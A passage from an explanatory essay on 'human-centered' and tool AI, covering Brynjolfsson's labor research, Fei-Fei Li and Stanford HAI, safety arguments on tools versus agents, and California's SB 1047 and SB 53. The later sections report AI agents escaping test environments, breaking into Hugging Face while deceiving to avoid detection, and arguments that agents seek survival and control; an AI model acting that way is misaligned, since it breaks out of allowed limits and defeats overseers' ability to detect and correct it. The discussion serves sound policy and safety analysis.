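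The same paper models this with a job made up of two tasks, the first of which only skilled workers can do well. For each skilled worker there are α workers in total. If AI takes over the first task, everyone can do the job, and total pay becomes 2α(1 − β)(1 − c), where β is the output lost by splitting up the job and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. If β is 0.5, c is 0.2 and α is 3, total pay in the industry is 2.4, whereas the skilled worker alone could previously have earned at most 1. If all the workers were skilled to begin with, α would instead be 1 and total pay with AI would be 0.8, which could be a cut.

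The model shows that automation can help workers as a group, but it assumes that labor is scarce. Firms therefore compete for workers, who receive everything that remains after the AI is paid for. Brynjolfsson fears an economy in which labor is no longer scarce, so the model leaves out much of the problem that concerns him.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticizes the distinction as vague and "empirically undertested." Brynjolfsson had offered Amazon as an example of augmentation because Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookstore instead of installing robot cashiers. The paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. This is a good objection because a company can augment its customers while weakening its workers' bargaining power.

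### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson has since looked for signs of substitution in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compare workers of the same age across the groups.

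They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them.

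One result is directly relevant to Li's second goal. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it more to complement their own work. This classification of occupations is based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, so it may not describe AI use in general.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute the explanation. They show that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and exposed jobs are common in rate-sensitive industries. The economists also point out that the 22-to-25 age band is narrow. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age stopped hiring for a year and laid nobody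 off, that group would shrink by a quarter as workers aged out of it, while other age groups stayed level.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's launch. Once they account for exposed jobs being more sensitive to interest rates, the period after the launch explains almost nothing more. Their unemployment data stop in October 2025, and new graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the researchers also studied LinkedIn profiles. They found that the classes of 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT appeared.

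Brynjolfsson's group answered the interest-rate argument in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), and added to the reply in August. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they control for exposure to rate increases. They concede that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

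The critics are probably right that something other than AI started the decline. The growth in the gap since 2025 is harder, though not impossible, for them to explain. A drop in hiring can take about four years to show up fully in a four-year age band, so a slump that began in 2022 could still have been widening the gap in 2026. If the gap keeps growing through 2027, that explanation will look much weaker.

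### Measurement and public computing

Stanford HAI also tries to measure the industry. The 2025 edition of its annual AI Index reported 233 recorded AI incidents in 2024, up 56 percent from the year before, though some of the rise may reflect better reporting. It also found that major developers seldom used standardized tests of safety and responsibility. In 2021 more than 100 researchers from the institute's new center published a report that introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The report warned that every product built on such a model can inherit its flaws. The center's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition added companies and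 changed some questions, so the fall only roughly indicates how much less open developers had become.

Li's main request of government has been the National AI Research Resource, which would give academic and nonprofit researchers computing power and data that they can't afford. She served on the federal task force that planned it. She told *Issues* that people trust ibuprofen without knowing how it works because both public and private researchers have studied it, and that AI needs the same independent scrutiny. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in early 2024, while Congress considered a bill to establish the resource at full scale. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations center to take over from the pilot. The case for the resource is stronger than for many AI subsidies, because outsiders can't check developers' safety claims unless they can run large models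 themselves.

### Li and the institute in 2026

In May 2026 Stanford merged the institute with its Data Science initiative, which brought a computing cluster called Marlowe. Landay directs the combined institute, which keeps the Stanford HAI name. Li became co-chair of its advisory council and special advisor on AI to Stanford's president. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era*, Landay says there is now much less time to shape AI for the public good. He wants open code, data and models, and teams of 20 to 30 people instead of the traditional lab of five. He is still working out what "human-centered AI" means in practice. For now he is pressing researchers to consider a project's effects on users, communities and society from the start, much as grant applicants already do for the Ethics and Society Review.

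In 2024 Li co-founded World Labs, which builds "world models," AI systems that learn from video and similar data how objects behave in three-dimensional space. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. The purchase closed in November, and Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist.

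World models could improve a surgeon's instruments or a rescue robot, which would fit Li's second goal. They could also run robots and vehicles without a human operator. Oreskovic describes such autonomous machines as a main reason for the industry's interest. If Li keeps her Stanford roles, she will be advising a university on AI while helping to run a company that sells chips to AI developers.

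Li's public position on military AI has changed too. In 2018, when Google faced protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, she said it was "deeply against my principles" to work on a project she thought would weaponize AI. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, contrasts this with Li's interview on Walter Isaacson's podcast, where she said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that armies would not use the tools her field builds. She said AI was sometimes needed to defend peace and sometimes needed controlling so that it didn't hurt people unnecessarily.

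The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2018 Li was describing what she would work on herself, while in 2026 she was predicting what armies will do. She had also supported the Maven contract in internal emails at Google and urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing it.

Her prediction is probably right, but it does little to help people decide which military uses to refuse. When Isaacson asked whether it was more dangerous for the military to use AI or for technology companies to withdraw from national security work, Li declined to take a side. Less than two weeks before her remarks appeared, her institute published a conference report headlined *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

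## What AI safety researchers dispute

Shneiderman and Li both assume that people can choose to keep AI a tool. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, disagree about whether that choice will last. Most of them rarely mention Shneiderman or Li and write about the general idea of tool AI, their term for AI that informs or assists people but does not pursue goals of its own in the world. One exception is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who answered Li by name in 2024 over a California bill.

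### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky made the case for tool AI in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute, a small research charity, wanted to work out which goals would be safe to give a superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a simpler option, an advanced AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. Tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always write the step that explains the action and leave out the step that carries it out.

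Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the explaining step is harder than it sounds. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, scientists may be unable to check the claim, and the full calculation would be far too long to read. The tool therefore has to choose what to tell them, which requires a model of what they will believe as a result. A tool that chooses explanations for their effect on people could end up manipulating those people without acting directly.

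Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, an example Shneiderman used in 1997 when he partly conceded the point to Maes. Supertools are therefore a broader category than Karnofsky's tools. Shneiderman accepts a surgical robot, which acts on the world, because a surgeon operates it.

### The argument from competition

Tool AI could lose out to agent AI even if it were perfectly safe. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually.

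The commercial argument starts with speed. If human approval takes a fraction *h* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Better software can never make it more than twice as fast as it is now, and a firm that removes the overseer can beat it.

The overseer contributes less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess," where people play in partnership with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Overseers also lose their skills through lack of practice. And most customers want a result more than advice,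 such as a car that drives itself rather than one that helps them drive.

The intellectual argument is that agents learn better because they choose what to learn from. For example, to find the point on a line that separates two categories, a program that learns from random examples needs roughly 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε. A program that picks its own examples can halve the range where the point could be each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is around 10 examples instead of 1,000.

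Gwern extends the point to programs that choose how long to compute, which parts of the input to focus on and how to design the next program. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

This second argument is a less serious problem for Shneiderman than the argument about speed, which gives developers a reason to remove the operator. Gwern counts almost any choice a program makes as an action, including which part of a picture to process. A system can make all those choices internally and still wait for its user before it does anything in the world. AlphaGo's practice games were also harmless to everyone else. The benefits of self-directed learning therefore give developers a reason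 to build adaptive software, but not much reason to remove the operator.

### Alternatives to general agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that competition need not produce general agents with open-ended goals. Customers want services, and developers can supply each one with a system that does a limited job. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep growing until it covered everything a general agent could do. Drexler expects people to stay involved because developers need human guidance to build what customers want.

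Drexler accepts that some services will use agents, but he disputes that a single, self-modifying agent would add much value. The leading companies now sell general-purpose agents, which is partly evidence against his view. However, users still tend to give those agents limited tasks, which is closer to what he described than to what he criticized.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain what people do, whereas current models learn to imitate or please them. The developers would also have to stop its forecasts from influencing events, because a prediction about an election could help bring about the predicted result. One solution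 is to have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

A Scientist AI could assist human researchers and also act as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. The agent would wait for a computer instead of a person, which addresses Gwern's point about speed but gives people less control over individual actions than Shneiderman wants. The proposal is still a research plan, and it is not yet known whether anyone can build a system this capable that has no goals.

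Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They describe five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between paths, runs tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits set in advance. The researchers say each step up increases the risk to people, because errors compound and an outsider who hijacks an agent can do more with it. They prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

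Their conclusion is close to Shneiderman's, but on their scale control passes from the human to the system as the level rises, which is what he disliked about Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An agent that writes its own code may be easier to control than a simpler one with access to someone's email, if it runs in a sealed environment with a full log and an undo button.

### How much people delegate

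The evidence on whether users are moving from tools to agents varies by product. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai, by whether people worked through a task with the AI or handed the task over with little further input. In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations were collaborative and 45 percent delegated. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that collaboration had increased slightly by February.

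People no longer use AI only through chat. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, with its coding agent Claude Code, which people also use for writing other than code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Across all kinds of work, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks.

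The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This gives Shneiderman some support, because it suggests that a product's design affects how much control people keep. The evidence is not conclusive, since people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason.

Gwern's bottleneck has appeared at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for a person. Because that figure is a share of the delays, not of the total running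 time, it can't be used in Gwern's formula to calculate how much faster the agents would run alone.

Anthropic sells agents and has reorganized its work around them, so other workplaces may look quite different. Its employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, an approach that resembles the supervisory control Shneiderman recommends. But people who lack the time to read everything will have to rely on samples and summaries. Competition can weaken human control in this way long before anyone decides to remove the human.

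### Goals that nobody chose

Anyone who relies on a control panel assumes that the machine will do what its settings indicate. Li makes a similar assumption when she says that a tool's values are human values, and Bengio and colleagues describe several ways it could be wrong. Developers may specify a goal so loosely that the system satisfies the wording without doing what they intended. Even if they specify it perfectly, the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behavior throughout training. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both make success more likely.

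*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They suggest that people should stop calling an AI just a tool once it can plan its way out of confinement. They also argue that companies can't simply decide to make docile systems, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent.

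*Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, from Li's institute, Stanford HAI, describes a September 2026 discussion of a more serious case. OpenAI agents had reached outside a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their paper against full autonomy. Hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period. They appeared to recognize that people might detect them, and they took steps to deceive. The political scientist Rob Reich, an associate director of the institute, said the apparent deliberate deception worried him more than the coordination. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because people can explain so little of how the most advanced models behave.

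These cases are weaker evidence of alien purposes than they first appear. The agents seem to have been trying to complete tasks that people had set, though nobody had chosen the methods they used.

Li's claim accurately describes who is responsible for AI but not how AI behaves, because a system made entirely from human materials can still do things no human wanted. Shneiderman's proposals for chatbots have the same weakness, since a slider for tone or format would neither reveal nor correct a hidden goal. The interlocks and audit trails he recommends elsewhere are more useful here, provided they run outside the system and don't depend on its cooperation.

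Li argued publicly over this with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that intelligent agents would soon want to survive and gain control, and that people would fail to keep them submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted researchers to give AI something like "maternal instincts," though he admitted he didn't know how.

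At the same conference, Li called this the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Her answer explains why Hinton's future is unattractive, since a baby is safe and loved but doesn't run the household. But her answer doesn't address his prediction, because people could value their agency highly and still lose it to a system they can't control. Hinton's proposal has a comparable gap, because developers who can't reliably make AI obey people may find it no easier to make AI love them.

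A company could also permit agents but require them to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under the second requirement, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had to stay inside their test environment.

A company can write a rule that its models must accept shutdown, but, as Bengio and colleagues describe, a model that behaves well in every test may still have learned something other than that rule.

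### What the law should require

Li's clearest dispute with safety researchers was over California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

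In an op-ed in *Fortune* that month, Li wrote that the bill would harm the people it was meant to help. She argued that no developer can foresee every use of a model, so it was unfair to hold the original developer responsible for what others did with it. She thought the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because a model they relied on might disappear. She expected universities to suffer most, since they depend on such models. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

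Bengio replied in the same magazine that he respected Li's work but disagreed with her about the bill, which he considered a measured first step. Supporters pointed out that the $100 million threshold excluded universities and small companies. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it would not have affected a model that a student had already downloaded. Developers would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care against extreme harm, not for every misuse. Critics of Li also noted that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in World Labs, which is a reason to examine her arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

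Her point about shutdown was mostly mistaken, but her point about universities was stronger than her critics acknowledged. Academic labs don't train models that cost $100 million, but they may download them. If a company such as Meta had decided that releasing its models was too legally risky, researchers would have lost access even though the law didn't apply to their labs. Supporters could say that a careful company had little to fear, but no court had yet decided what reasonable care meant for an AI model.

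Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He said it could therefore give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did just as much harm. He also announced that Li would help the state develop a better approach. She led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

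Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It took no position on particular bills, but it recommended that the state:

- make developers publish more about their safety practices, security and testing
- protect employees who report dangers
- encourage outside evaluation, and give legal protection to researchers who test models in good faith
- set up a system for reporting incidents
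- avoid relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate

The report also argued that governments should prepare for some harms before they occur. It compared this to nuclear weapons, whose damage can be foreseen without an explosion. This brought Li closer to the safety researchers than her op-ed had. They still differed mainly over enforcement, since the report emphasized disclosure while SB 1047 had relied on liability.

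Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. It drew mostly on the report's sections on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The legislators evidently thought some models might not behave like tools, since reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such deception must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

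SB 53 does not require outside audits or a means of shutdown, and it omits the legal protection for independent researchers that the report had recommended. It still defines the models it covers by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although its heaviest duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's first annual summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027, so the public can't yet judge how well the reporting works.
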